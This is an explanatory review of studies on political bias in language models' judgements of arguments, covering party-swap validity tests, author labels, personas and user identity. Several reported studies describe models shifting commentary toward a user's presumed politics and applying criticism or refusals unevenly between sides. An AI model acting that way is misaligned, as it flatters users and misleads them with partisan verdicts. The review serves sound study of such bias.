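The 16 configurations came from four model families: OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, Google's Gemma 2, Meta's Llama 3, and Mistral's models. Most of the open models ran at both full and reduced numerical precision, which made little difference to accuracy. Two were variants that another company had tuned for German. The models could reason at any length before giving a verdict.

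### The bias score

A model can make two kinds of mistake on these arguments. It can accept an invalid argument, which gives that side undeserved credit, or reject a valid one, which denies it credit it deserves. If A is the number of invalid arguments that the model wrongly accepts, and J the number of valid ones that it wrongly rejects, then A − J is the net favour that the side receives. The bias score subtracts the left's net favour from the right's and divides by N, the number of arguments on each side:

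bias = [(A_right − J_right) − (A_left − J_left)] / N

A negative score means that the mistakes favour the left. Gubelmann and Karray call A "false positives" and J "false negatives" because they treat "valid" as the positive verdict. For a fallacy detector, a positive verdict means that an argument is fallacious, so A would be false negatives and J false positives.

The worked example has 1,000 arguments on each side. The model wrongly accepts 100 right-leaning arguments and wrongly rejects 30, a net favour of 70. It wrongly accepts 150 left-leaning arguments and wrongly rejects 45, a net favour of 105. The score is (70 − 105) / 1,000, or −3.5%.

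The formula looks as if it depends on which verdicts are mistakes, but a little algebra removes that dependence. Suppose that V of the N arguments on each side are valid. The model accepts V − J of these, plus A invalid ones, so it accepts V + (A − J) in total. V is the same for both sides and cancels when one total is subtracted from the other. What remains is

bias = (right-leaning arguments accepted − left-leaning arguments accepted) / N

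If 500 of each side's arguments in the worked example are valid, the model accepts 570 right-leaning and 605 left-leaning arguments, and the gap is again 35 in 1,000. The bias score is therefore the gap between the two sides' flag rates. Because half of each side's arguments are invalid, that gap is evidence of bias here, unlike in real speeches.

This makes the bias score robust to some errors in the answer key. One formal argument that the key marks as invalid assumes that any Republican politician is comparable to any Democratic one, and concludes that Haley is not inferior to Harris. If "comparable" means about equally good, the conclusion follows, and a model that accepts the argument loses accuracy unfairly. But the left-leaning version has the same flaw, so accepting both doesn't change a model's bias score.

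The disadvantage is that opposite mistakes cancel out. A model that wrongly accepted 100 right-leaning arguments, wrongly rejected another 100 and made no mistakes on left-leaning ones would score zero. It would meet the standard of equal flag rates but fall far short of equal error rates. A score near zero rules out a consistent preference for one party, but it doesn't show that the model judges both parties' arguments equally well.

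### A small lean to the left in English

In English, the 16 configurations accepted left-leaning arguments an average of about six percentage points more often than right-leaning ones when the prompt had no examples, a bias of −6%. The average bias was −3% with 8 examples and −4% with 32.

| Model | No examples | 8 examples | 32 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2 | +1 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −2 | −5 | −6 |
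| Gemma2-9B, full precision | −5 | +3 | +3 |
| Llama3-70B, full precision | −4 | −4 | −4 |
| Llama3-8B, reduced precision | −12 | −3 | −7 |
| Mistral-7B, full precision | −10 | −12 | −9 |
| Average of 16 configurations, English | −6 | −3 | −4 |
| Average of 16 configurations, German | −3 | −1 | +1 |

*Bias scores in percent. Negative scores favour the left.*

With no examples, every configuration leaned left in English, though GPT-4o leaned only slightly. With 32 examples, twelve leaned left, three leaned right and GPT-4o scored zero. The examples were balanced between the parties and between valid and invalid arguments, so they didn't favor either side.

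Average bias rose by roughly 0.4 points between 8 and 32 examples, according to the individual scores. Gubelmann and Karray read too much into this increase when they suggest that more examples would make the bias worse. The largest improvement came from going from no examples to some. The averages also combine all the instructions, so they don't show whether telling a model to ignore the content reduced its bias.

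A significance test on the English data found a leftward bias in 11 of the 16 configurations and a rightward bias in none. The test treated about 9,600 answers per model as independent observations, but most came from three runs of the same 3,216 prompts, and many prompts repeated an argument under a different instruction. If the three runs had produced identical answers, ten of the eleven results would still be significant, all but Gemma2-27B's. The repeated arguments weaken the evidence further, and how much depends on how similar a model's answers were across instructions. The shared direction of bias across models from four developers is better evidence of a real effect than any single model's result.

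In German, the models did not lean consistently to either side. Some shifted from left to right as the number of examples grew, and the averages stayed within three points of zero. The models were also less accurate, with 67% of verdicts correct at 32 examples compared with 77% in English.

Flaws in the German arguments may have hidden some bias. In Gubelmann and Karray's published list of patterns, an argument that the SVP's Esther Friedli is a worse politician than the SP's Eva Herzog is labelled right-leaning, although its conclusion favours the left. Its twin favours the right but is labelled left-leaning. If the experiment used these labels, a leftward preference on those arguments would have counted as a rightward one and pulled the score towards zero. The mislabelled arguments make up only a sixth of the formal patterns, so they could hardly account for the whole difference from English.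 Another pattern compares the SP with itself, and one of the six pairs of invalid twins uses a different adjective for each party. The German result is therefore weak evidence that models are fairer about Swiss politics.

### An irrelevant sentence mattered more than the party

The sentence about the sunrise affected the verdicts much more than the party did. With no examples in the prompt, the models accepted about 20% of the valid arguments that contained the sunrise sentence. With 32 examples, they accepted about 60%.

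Adding a premise can't make a formally valid argument invalid, since the conclusion still follows from the original premises. An added premise could arguably make a material argument worse, because some theorists hold that good arguments should have only relevant premises. But the models reacted in much the same way to both kinds of argument, so they probably weren't applying that theory. Gubelmann and Karray conclude that the models were using shallow heuristics, rules of thumb that often give the right answer without requiring an understanding of validity.

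The sentence appeared equally often on both sides, so it couldn't create a party bias in this experiment. It could in real use, because a model that penalizes digressions would wrongly flag more valid arguments from a politician who digresses more. Similarly, a detector that over-flags appeals to experts would hurt the side that cites experts most.

The party bias was small compared with the models' general errors. With 32 English examples, GPT-4o-mini correctly rejected 96% of the invalid arguments but also wrongly rejected 27% of the valid ones. Mistral-7B had the opposite problem and accepted over 70% of the invalid arguments. A teacher who used either model to mark essays would misjudge many arguments from both sides, and students whose arguments favoured the right would be treated slightly worse.

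### Chess players and poker players

A preference for Democrats might be part of a wider tendency to favour whichever group models associate with intelligence, or whichever name is more common in their training data. To test this, Gubelmann and Karray rebuilt the English arguments around chess players and poker players, with Magnus Carlsen and Phil Ivey in place of the politicians. A typical argument is that Carlsen is the better tactician because any chess player is tactically superior to any poker player.

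With no examples in the prompt, the 14 configurations in this control had an average bias of −7% in favour of chess, slightly larger than the −6% in favour of Democrats. The average was still −7% with 8 examples, but only −1% with 32. Gubelmann and Karray infer that the political bias is more firmly rooted, since it was still −4% when the preference for chess had almost disappeared.

The average hides a lot of variation between models. With 32 examples, one version of Llama3-70B favoured poker by 10 points while GPT-4o-mini favoured chess by 8, and such opposite preferences largely cancelled out. Ignoring direction, the bias averaged about 5 points in both the control and the political test. Individual models therefore still favoured one group in the control, but they no longer favoured the same one.

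The two tests still differ. In the control, seven configurations leaned towards chess and five towards poker, whereas in the political test twelve leaned towards Democrats and three towards Republicans. Llama3-70B's bias in the control switched from chess to poker as examples were added, but its political bias hardly changed. These results support the claim that the political preference is more stable across models and prompts, but not the stronger claim that a model's verdicts are more biased about politics than about games.

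The comparison has two other weaknesses. Gubelmann and Karray ran the control once and the political test three times. They also describe the control's scores as covering only invalid formal arguments in the caption, but as the overall bias in the main text. If the caption is correct, the −1% and the −4% don't measure quite the same thing.

### Whether the twins are exact

The formal twins come closest to a pure party swap, and they produced a larger bias than the material twins (−5% in English, compared with −3%). Gubelmann and Karray had expected the opposite, because a material inference leaves more room for a judge's own perspective. The result makes it harder to blame the bias on the choice of issues. It also rules out the defence that a model might reasonably have different expectations of different politicians, because beliefs about Harris or Haley don't affect whether a conclusion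 follows from its premises.

Word order is another possible explanation. In the published English patterns, the premise about party membership always names the Democrat first, as in "Harris is a Democrat and Haley a Republican". The conclusion that Haley is superior to Harris reverses that order, which might make the argument slightly harder to follow than one concluding that Harris is superior to Haley. The order of the premises is known to affect models' judgements of validity, so the order of the names might too.

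Some conclusions use "inferior" or a negation, which reverses the pattern, but not often enough to balance it. The names match in four of the six left-leaning formal patterns and two of the six right-leaning ones. For this imbalance to explain the whole five-point bias, models would have to accept arguments with matching names about 15 points more often than the others. That is a large effect, but the sunrise sentence had a larger one. Chess took the Democrats' place in the control, and in Gubelmann and Karray's examples, the matching premise names the chess player first. The same feature of the wording could therefore have caused both the preference for Democrats and the initial preference for chess.

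The material patterns do balance the order of the names, and they still showed a bias of −3%, but their twins involve different issues. Each half of the experiment therefore controls for something the other doesn't, and both show a left-leaning bias. The most natural reading is that the models slightly preferred Democratic conclusions, though the exact size of the preference is uncertain. Repeating the formal half with the Republican named first would be an easy way to settle the matter.

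### From validity to fallacy labels

Gubelmann and Karray asked whether arguments were valid and never asked for a named fallacy such as "ad hominem" or "hasty generalization". Their invalid arguments also don't resemble the ones that cause trouble in political debate. Hardly anyone argues, for example, that Haley is the better politician because Republicans are taller. A political preference has more opportunity to influence judgments about whether an expert is qualified or a personal attack is relevant. The material half of the experiment doesn't test such judgments, because its invalid arguments contradict themselves.

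The arguments are also unusually explicit about which side they support, because each one names two parties and concludes that one side's politician is better or preferable. Most real political arguments are about a policy, and a model has to infer which side benefits. Gubelmann and Karray acknowledge that their dataset is schematic and expect models to be considerably less accurate on real arguments. It is less clear whether the party bias would also be greater, since a model can't favour an argument because of the side it supports without identifying that side.

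A closer test could use the wetlands example, replacing Thompson with an invented Senator Morris and changing only her party between the two versions. An evenhanded model should flag the objection about her arrest but not the one about the developer's money, whichever party she belongs to. It would measure both wrongful flags and missed fallacies on arguments that require judgement.

The age of the models is as serious a limitation as the wording. GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 all date from 2024, and no one appears to have published a repeat of the experiment on models from 2025 or 2026. The nearest newer evidence concerns belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument's validity by whether its conclusion is believable. *Instructed to Bias* (2023) traces the effect to experiments on people by Evans and colleagues in 1983, and tested language models with conclusions such as "cigarettes are addictive"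 and its denial.

Belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable, would produce the pattern that Gubelmann and Karray found if a model finds it more believable that Harris is a good politician than that Haley is. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) measured this bias in 14 models using syllogisms, which are short deductive arguments with two premises. It compared each model's accuracy when the conclusion fit common sense with its accuracy when the conclusion defied it. The average gap was about 11 percentage points. The gap was 31.6 points for Llama 3.3 70B, which got 54% of the counterintuitive syllogisms right, but 1.4 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.8 for OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B. Even a recent model, a version of Qwen3 trained to reason step by step, had a gap of 28 points.

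These syllogisms weren't political, so they can't show that the party bias has disappeared. They do suggest that the plausibility of a conclusion had little effect on how the best models of 2025 judged the validity of simple arguments. Such models would probably show little bias on arguments as easy as those about Haley and Harris, partly because the score can't be large when mistakes are rare. A model that gets 99% of the arguments right can score at most 2% in either direction, even if every mistake favours the same party. GPT-4o got about 98% of the English arguments right with 32 examples, so its score could be at most about 4%. A low score from a more accurate model would mean that the model rarely treats a party's simple arguments unfairly, but it wouldn't show how the model handles arguments hard enough to cause mistakes.

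A model's political opinions are a poor guide to its bias on this test. *Large Means Left* (2025) compared models' positions with those of German parties and found that every model agreed more with left-leaning parties than with right-leaning ones, and that this lean increased with model size. In the party-swap test, however, Llama3-70B was less biased than the smaller Llama3-8B when neither was given examples. A larger model may express more left-leaning opinions and still be better at keeping them out of its judgements of validity. Two Llama models are too few to establish that, but they are enough to show that we should not infer biased fallacy labels from a political questionnaire alone.

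*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that current models such as GPT-5.5 treat paired political topics differently when they write about them at length. This result doesn't show whether models apply fallacy labels evenhandedly, because an essay leaves far more room for differences in tone and emphasis than a one-word verdict on a fixed argument.

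### Another contested label: terrorism

A swap test would also suit the word "terrorism". People use it, like a fallacy label, both to classify and to condemn, and they disagree about where it applies. Huff and Kertzer (2017), in *People are more likely to describe a violent event as terrorism*, surveyed the public to learn which features of an incident lead people to use the word. Respondents applied it more readily to bombings than to hostage-takings, and more readily when the motive was to change a policy than when it was a personal dispute. They also applied it more readily to Muslim perpetrators.

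Some of these differences are legitimate. Many definitions of terrorism require a political aim, so a personal dispute is a good reason to withhold the label. The perpetrator's religion is not a good reason to withhold it if the act and the motive are the same. A swap test of the terrorism label would therefore have to hold the motive fixed, just as a party swap has to hold the quality of the argument fixed.

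Suppose a language model took such a test and was more likely to call the same incidents terrorism when the perpetrator was Muslim rather than Christian, and when he was right-wing rather than left-wing.

The two differences wouldn't fit a single political lean. Critics on the left would probably object to the harsher treatment of Muslims, while critics on the right would see the harsher treatment of right-wing perpetrators as a sign of a left-leaning model. The model might instead have learned which perpetrators writers most often call terrorists and be repeating both associations. If fallacy labels worked the same way, a model could be harsher on the right for one fallacy and on the left for another, depending on whom people usually accuse of it. An average across all fallacies, like the single bias score for validity, could then be near zero even if the individual labels were applied unevenly.

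## Experiments that change the named author, the model's role or the user

A party-swap test changes which side an argument favours. Researchers can also keep the argument the same and change its stated author, the character the model is playing, or the user. All three vary in ordinary use. A journalist might paste in a quotation with a senator's name attached, a company might tell its chatbot to speak as a conservative commentator, and a user might mention voting for the Greens before asking whether an opponent's argument is fallacious.

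Most experiments of this kind measure whether a model agrees with a statement, how it classifies the statement, or whether it gives way to the user, not whether it calls an argument fallacious. A model can agree with a conclusion and still reject an argument for it. For example, it can accept that the climate is warming and still flag a talk-show host's argument for this as fallacious. An effect on agreement is therefore a reason to suspect a similar effect on fallacy labels, but it doesn't establish one.

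### Human and AI authors

In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) asked 505 people in the United States to rate the logical accuracy of 32 comments on news articles on a scale from 1 to 5. Half of the comments, which came from the CoCoLoFa benchmark, contained a fallacy. One group saw no information about the author. The other four groups read that the author was a human, an AI, a human with AI assistance, or an AI with human assistance. Three language models then rated the same comments under the same five conditions.

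| Who rated the comments | Comments with a fallacy | Comments without a fallacy |
|---|---|---|
| People, no author label | 2.40 | about 3.8 |
| People, "AI" | 2.53 | about 3.8 |
| People, "AI with human assistance" | 2.59 | about 3.8 |
| People, "human" | 3.35 | about 3.8 |
| People, "human with AI assistance" | 3.37 | about 3.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.68 | 3.38 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.35 | 3.59 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.19 | 2.85 |

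*Average ratings of logical accuracy. The models' figures combine all five conditions.*

Participants who saw no label rated the fallacious comments well below the others. When the label credited a human, alone or with AI assistance, people rated the same fallacious comments almost a point higher, while their ratings of the other comments hardly changed. Participants who saw these labels also finished about three minutes sooner, which Nahar and colleagues take as a sign that they relied on the reassuring label instead of reading carefully.

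The models' ratings barely depended on the label. A statistical test found a small overall effect, but no two labels differed significantly after correction for multiple comparisons, and no label narrowed the gap in ratings between fallacious comments and the rest. However, the models distinguished fallacious comments from the others less sharply than people did. Without a label, people rated fallacious comments about 1.4 points lower, compared with 1.2 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.7 for GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

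This is direct evidence that a source cue can have almost no effect on a model's judgement of fallacies, but it doesn't extend to party labels. Nahar and colleagues deliberately chose articles on fairly neutral subjects, such as digital rights and culture, checked the comments for political slant, and never told a model an author's party. Unlike "written by a Republican", the labels they used give no hint of what the author believes about the topic.

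Stated authorship does affect models' judgments in some tasks. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) tested labels that attributed a text to the judging model or to another author. The labels shifted the scores on every aspect of quality, while the texts' real origin made no significant difference. Nahar and colleagues suggest that sensitivity to the source depends on the task and the model.

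### Authors whose opinions a model can guess

An author label may matter more when it suggests what the author thinks. In *Source framing triggers systematic bias in large language models* (*Science Advances*, 2025), Germani and Spitale collected 192,000 assessments from four models: OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, xAI's Grok 2 and a model from Mistral. Each model first wrote 50 statements on each of 24 contested topics, from pandemic lockdowns to the war in Ukraine. All four then rated their agreement with every statement, once with no author named and nine times with a different author named each time. The named authors included "a person", a person from China, France or the United States, and each of the four models.

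In the preprint of *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (2025), the models largely agreed with one another when the author was hidden, with average agreement scores above 90% for every pairing of writer and judge. Attributing the statements to a person from China lowered all four models' scores. DeepSeek Reasoner, a Chinese model, had the largest drop, about 6 percentage points across all topics and 24 points on international politics, where Grok 2's score fell by 14 points and o3-mini's by less than 3.

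Scores changed most when the statement clashed with the author's presumed opinions. DeepSeek Reasoner gave a defence of Taiwan's independence 85% when the author was "a person" and 0% when the author was from China, on the grounds that a Chinese author would support the One-China principle. Grok 2's score for a statement in favour of universal public healthcare fell from 95% to 0% when the author was described as American. Germani and Spitale infer that the models treat people as sharing their government's position, and then judge the statement from that position. They don't think the models are hostile to Chinese people as such. On the war in Gaza, DeepSeek Reasoner agreed slightly more with statements from a Chinese author and slightly less with those from an American.

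The two experiments used different labels, questions and generations of models, so comparing their results can't show which difference mattered most. Nahar and colleagues asked about the logic of comments on neutral topics, while Germani and Spitale asked for agreement with statements on divisive ones. Checking a political argument for fallacies is also a question about reasoning, so Nahar and colleagues' result suggests that a model might ignore the author's party label. But the label also indicates what the author probably believes, and Germani and Spitale's result suggests that it would matter most when the author argues against the party's position.

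### Party names and partisan organisations

An older experiment did use party names, but it had models classify the position of statements, not their quality. Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024), in *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, took 200 statements on immigration from Austrian election manifestos and inserted the name of one of four parties or no name. Two GPT models and two Llama models then classified each statement as positive, negative or neutral about immigration. Compared with no name, the Greens' name made "positive" about 14 percentage points more likely, and the far-right Freedom Party's name made "negative" about 17 points more likely.

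Part of this effect may be reasonable. The statement "We stand for a modern and objective immigration policy", for example, could mean many things, and knowing the party helps a reader guess which was intended. Human coders made the same adjustment in the study that Vallejo Vera and Driggers repeated, but only for the Greens and the Freedom Party. The models also reacted to the two centrist parties, and the effects were larger.

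A similar guess could change a fallacy label, because everyday arguments often leave something out. Suppose a politician says that if the council relaxes one planning rule, it will soon relax others. A charitable reader might assume the politician knows of similar cases where this happened, while an uncharitable one would call it a slippery slope, the fallacy of predicting a chain of bad consequences without good reason. A model might make the charitable assumption more often for one party than for the other. None of the experiments with party names has tested this, but a party name could plausibly affect the fallacy label in this way even when the model otherwise judges only the reasoning.

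The closest test of political labels on argument quality comes from Loi (2026), in *Epistemic Constitutionalism*, which summarises the author's preregistered study. Five chat models and one specialised evaluator rated the strength of six short arguments about AI policy, Germany's limit on public debt and Swiss nuclear power. Each argument appeared under the names of different organisations or politicians, in separate requests. On OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, Loi compared CODEPINK, a left-wing antiwar group, with College Republicans:

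| Argument | Attributed to CODEPINK | Attributed to College Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| For AI policy based on national security | 0.359 | 0.639 |
| For AI policy based on civil rights | 0.742 | 0.721 |

*Average strength on a scale from 0 to 1.*

The national-security argument scored 0.28 lower when it was attributed to CODEPINK than when it was attributed to the Republicans, while the civil-rights argument scored very slightly higher. A general bias against CODEPINK would have lowered both scores by about the same amount. Loi's explanation, which is close to Germani and Spitale's, is that the model rated the national-security argument as weaker because an antiwar group was unlikely to make it. The study had no version without a named source, so it can't show whether CODEPINK's name lowered the score or the Republicans' name raised it.

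Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 also showed effects that depended on the combination of source and argument. GPT-4o and the specialised evaluator showed only small ones, though Loi warns that this doesn't prove they ignore sources. A mismatch between source and argument doesn't fully explain the results, because Sonnet 4.5 also treated two German sources differently when both were on the same side of the debt debate. Loi finds no general rule that favours the left or the right.

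If models penalise arguments from unexpected sources, they would be more likely to flag an argument for gun control when it comes from a Republican, and an argument against it when it comes from a Democrat. The two effects could cancel out in a comparison of the parties' flag rates, even though the author's name had changed many verdicts. A test in which every politician takes the usual party line would miss the effect too. To detect it, researchers would need to pair each party with both positions, as Loi did with his sources.

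It is sometimes legitimate to consider the source of an argument, and Loi argues against a blanket rule of ignoring it. If a senator defends a bill by saying she has read a secret report in its favour, her listeners have to decide whether to trust her. Her record and motives are then relevant, in line with Walton's question about a source's personal reliability. They may also trust her more if she loses something by supporting the bill, such as her party's approval. But if she argues that the bill would raise revenue and sets out the calculation, the calculation is equally good whoever presents it. An evenhanded model could consider the source in the first case and not in the second, as long as it did so for both parties.

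In Loi's earlier exploratory audit, Claude Sonnet 4 counted an unexpected opinion against one politician but in favour of another. It lowered its rating of an argument for Germany's debt limit from 0.65 to 0.60 when the author was Saskia Esken, a Social Democrat, because the position didn't fit her party. In another run, it raised its rating of an argument for loosening the limit from 0.65 to 0.75 when the author was Christian Lindner, a fiscal conservative. Its explanation was that the problem must be serious if even he wanted reform. These are single runs in which the model saw several versions of an argument in one conversation, so they illustrate the problem but don't measure how common it is.

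### Models with a political persona

Developers and users can also tell a model to adopt a persona, such as a conservative farmer or a progressive student. The model might then engage in motivated reasoning, which means reasoning towards a conclusion that suits one's interests or identity. In *Persona-Assigned Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Motivated Reasoning*, Dash, Reymond and colleagues (2026) gave eight models political and demographic personas. They asked the models to tell true headlines from false ones and to evaluate numerical evidence, including evidence about gun control.

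Psychologists have given people similar numerical tasks because the obvious answer can be wrong. Suppose that crime fell in 220 of 300 cities that banned handguns in public, and in 80 of 100 cities that didn't. A careless reader might compare 220 with 80 and conclude that the ban worked. But crime fell in 73% of the cities with a ban and 80% of those without one, which is evidence against that conclusion. Someone who wants the ban to work has a reason to stop at the first comparison, while an opponent has a reason to check the percentages.

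Dash and colleagues found that models with a political persona were up to 90% more likely to evaluate the gun-control evidence correctly when the correct answer suited the persona's politics. At that maximum, a model that was right 40% of the time when the answer went against the persona's politics would be right 76% of the time when it suited them. Personas also reduced the models' ability to tell true headlines from false ones by up to 9%. Prompts meant to remove the bias mostly failed.

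The gun-control task is closer to fallacy detection than an agreement score is, because the model must decide whether evidence supports a conclusion, and there is a correct answer. But the model isn't judging someone else's argument. The persona may have made the model worse at evaluating evidence that conflicts with the persona's views, or the model may have predicted the answer such a person would give. In the second case, it was following its instructions, and we can learn little from its mistakes about how it would judge evidence without a persona. A user who receives the verdict without knowing about the persona is affected the same way in both cases.

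Hate-speech moderation resembles fallacy labelling because the model must decide whether a critical label applies to someone else's words. Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025), in *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*, started with 200,000 short descriptions of invented people. They had each model answer a political questionnaire in the role of each person, then selected the 400 personas with the most extreme answers. The models then classified posts as hateful or not while playing these personas.

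The personas hardly changed overall accuracy. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B got 80.8% of ordinary posts right without a persona and 81.3% with one. But the personas clearly affected results on 688 Reddit posts that attacked political groups, all of which the dataset's annotators had judged hateful.

| Target of the attack | Llama-3.1-8B, left-wing persona | Llama-3.1-8B, right-wing persona | Llama-3.1-70B, left-wing persona | Llama-3.1-70B, right-wing persona |
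|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 66% | 48% | 70% | 51% |
| Democrats | 55% | 42% | 65% | 49% |
| Republicans | 51% | 41% | 56% | 68% |
| Right-wingers | 57% | 43% | 63% | 76% |

*Share of hateful posts that the model flagged.*

In the smaller Llama model, left-wing personas were stricter regardless of which side was attacked. In the larger one, each side's personas flagged more of the attacks on their own side. Qwen2.5-32B showed the same pattern, though less strongly. Civelli and colleagues suggest that the effect grows with model size, but they tested only three text models, and one came from a different family.

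Because every political post was hateful, the figures show only how often the models missed hate speech, not how often they wrongly flagged acceptable posts. They still suggest that an overall accuracy score can hide political bias. If a persona made a model miss more of its own side's fallacies and fewer of the other side's, the model's overall accuracy might not change.

Models without personas behaved differently in *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (Pate, He and colleagues, 2026), which repeated four American studies from 2013 to 2016 with ten models. The original studies used various cues to make people reason in a partisan way. For example, people who expected to justify their party preference moved closer to their party's position on an energy law. In another study, people who read that the parties were deeply divided on an issue rated arguments for their own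 party's position as stronger. The models read the same material and answered the same questions.

None of the models closely reproduced how people's opinions changed between conditions. Two of the studies also collected ratings of argument strength, which are more relevant to fallacy labels than opinions are. Pate and colleagues compared the models' ratings with people's using a rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. For arguments about oil drilling and a proposed immigration law, the correlations ranged from 0.23 to 0.52. For arguments about tax cuts and an education bill, they ranged from −0.08 to 0.18, and none was statistically significant.

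These results don't show that models without personas are evenhanded. A model that always preferred the Democratic argument, whatever cue it received, would not reproduce the human pattern but would still be biased. The models may also have failed to reproduce that pattern because, without a persona, they had no party preference to justify. Many answers are also missing. Only three of the ten models answered often enough for Pate and colleagues to analyse their opinions in all four studies, and refusal rates tended to depend on the cue or the topic.

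Pate and colleagues added demographic descriptions in one study, about fracking and carbon nanotubes, but the models still didn't respond as people had. Personas therefore don't produce human-like motivated reasoning in every task. This is compatible with Dash and colleagues' result, because they tested whether models interpreted evidence correctly, while this study asked for opinions on new technologies.

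The tax and education study also found that people's opinions closely matched their ratings of which side had the stronger arguments, with a correlation of 0.90. For the models, the correlation ranged from 0.19 to 0.66. A model's agreement with a position is therefore a poor substitute for its judgement of the argument, and a bias in one might not appear in the other.

### The user's politics

A model might be harder to persuade when the user is from one political side, or it might tell users from both sides what they want to hear.

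Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues (2026), in *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates*, found evidence of the first. They ran nearly 150,000 conversations in which simulated users tried to persuade a model over five turns. To separate the users' politics from the position they defended, they had left-wing and right-wing users argue for the same position. For example, both might oppose a tax increase, but the left-wing user would object to the burden on workers and the right-wing user to government overreach.

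When a model initially disagreed, left-wing users persuaded it more often than right-wing users did, by 9.4 percentage points after statistical adjustment. Models were also 13.6 points more likely to accept left-wing users' arguments. Even when users argued for conservative positions, models accepted 37% of left-wing users' arguments by the last turn, but only 11% of those from users on the radical right.

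The users revealed their politics through their arguments rather than a label, so the arguments had to differ, and the models may have responded to the arguments rather than to the people. One model, GPT-5.6 Sol, wrote the initial arguments for all the users. Human annotators checked samples for comparable quality, but GPT-5.6 Sol could still have written somewhat more persuasive arguments from left-wing values. The experiment shows that the models were more receptive to left-wing reasons for the same conclusion, but not that they would treat an identical argument differently because of who presented it.

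Elbouanani and colleagues also rebuilt 5,376 real debates between people on the website Debate.org. When a model was given both sides of a debate, it favored the left-wing participant in 61% of the eligible comparisons and the right-wing participant in 33%. The website's voters had been more evenly split, especially over participants at the political extremes. But real debaters choose their own topics and differ in skill, so the controlled experiment is the better test.

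All four models that responded to the users were from the Qwen and Llama families, so the result may not hold for the leading commercial models. The preference also changed with further training. After training on political articles from Wikipedia, Qwen3-8B was 13 points more likely to accept arguments from left-wing users than from right-wing users. After training on matching articles from Grokipedia, xAI's online encyclopedia, it was about one point more likely to accept arguments from right-wing users.

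Accepting an argument is different from finding no fallacy in it. A model might accept a fallacious argument because it already favors the conclusion, or reject a sound one because it gives more weight to other considerations. This experiment and Gubelmann and Karray's party-swap test both found a left-leaning preference, which was smaller in the party-swap test, but their questions are too different for one result to confirm the other.

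The second possibility is sycophancy, the tendency of models to adapt their answers to a user's views. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models to comment on short news items about 450 political dilemmas. Each prompt included the user's political group (such as "Committed Conservatives"), the user's opinion, both, or neither. A panel of three language models, two of them among the 13, scored each comment from −10 (strongly left-leaning) to +10 (strongly right-leaning).

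Describing the user changed every model's comments, even when the user expressed no opinion. The comments shifted towards the view that a member of the described group would be expected to hold. The size of the effect varied greatly between models. The gap between the most left-wing and most right-wing responses to these descriptions was almost 16 points for the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 and 4 points for Mistral Small 3.2.

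Models that reacted strongly to a user's identity tended to react weakly to a stated opinion. Llama 3.3 70B was among the least affected by identity but moved by about 10 points between left-wing and right-wing opinions. Kimi K2.5 moved slightly away from stated opinions. When a user described as a Committed Conservative expressed a left-wing opinion, Kimi's comments shifted almost 7 points to the right. A test with only stated opinions would have missed the effect of identity on this model.

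Fu and colleagues measured the slant of a model's commentary, but not how it judges arguments. If fallacy labels worked the same way, conservative and progressive users would each see more flags on the other side's arguments. The flag rates might balance across equal numbers of both kinds of user, even though each user received partisan verdicts. A chatbot with memory could pick up the user's politics from an earlier conversation. To detect this bias, researchers would have to submit the same argument on behalf of users with different politics and compare the verdicts.

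Individual users might find such a bias hard to spot. In Fu and colleagues' experiment, a user's political identity alone changed the slant of the model's comments, but with fewer obvious signs of one-sidedness than a stated opinion. The judging models flagged 9% of comments for leaving out one side's facts or arguments when the model had no information about the user, 20% when it had only the user's political identity, and 28% when it had only the user's opinion.

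## Uneven criticism in models' open-ended answers

A model can treat one side's arguments more harshly without using the word "fallacy". Suppose a user pastes in two opinion columns, one for gun control and one against it, and asks for comments on each. The model's comments might include a request for the source of the first column's crime statistics but no such request for the second column's figures. Users probably ask chatbots for comments, summaries and drafts much more often than they ask whether an argument is fallacious, so this unevenness could affect more people than uneven labeling would.

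Tests of models' open-ended answers give only indirect evidence about how models apply fallacy labels, because in most of these tests the model writes about a topic instead of judging someone else's argument.

### The same request about two sides

Phan and colleagues, most of whom work at the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, compiled 50 pairs of topics. Each pair has one topic that Americans associate with the left and one they associate with the right, such as Barack Obama and Ronald Reagan, or labor unions and the Chamber of Commerce. A model receives the same requests about both topics. The requests use five templates, including "Argue that..." and "Tell me how... Don't hold back!", each with four versions: good, bad, right and wrong. This makes 1,000 pairs of requests (50 × 5 × 4).

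In one example, GPT-5.5 declined to make "a blanket attack on Islam" and criticised particular laws and movements instead. Given the same request about Christianity, it listed ten kinds of harm, from colonialism to moral hypocrisy. A reader who saw only one of these answers might not notice anything wrong.

A language model acts as judge and compares the two answers using a list of 38 techniques that can slant a text. Many concern wording, such as putting one side's terms in scare quotes. Others concern reasoning, such as "asymmetric skepticism", which means scrutinising claims that support one side while accepting the other side's at face value, and "weaponized nuance", which means calling a matter complex only when the simple conclusion is unwelcome. The list also includes textbook fallacies such as straw men, personal attacks and assuming that one event caused another because it came first.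 The judge must detect whether the model being tested commits these fallacies more often against one side in its own answers.

Phan and colleagues report two scores. Sentiment Consistency measures balanced rhetoric, with the judge rating each pair of answers as showing no bias, slight bias or frequent bias. Helpfulness Consistency measures substantive help, and here the judge rates each answer separately as unhelpful, partially helpful or helpful. Refusing, moralising, hedging heavily and arguing for the opposite of what the user requested lower the helpfulness score.

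| Model | Balanced rhetoric | Substantive help |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% |
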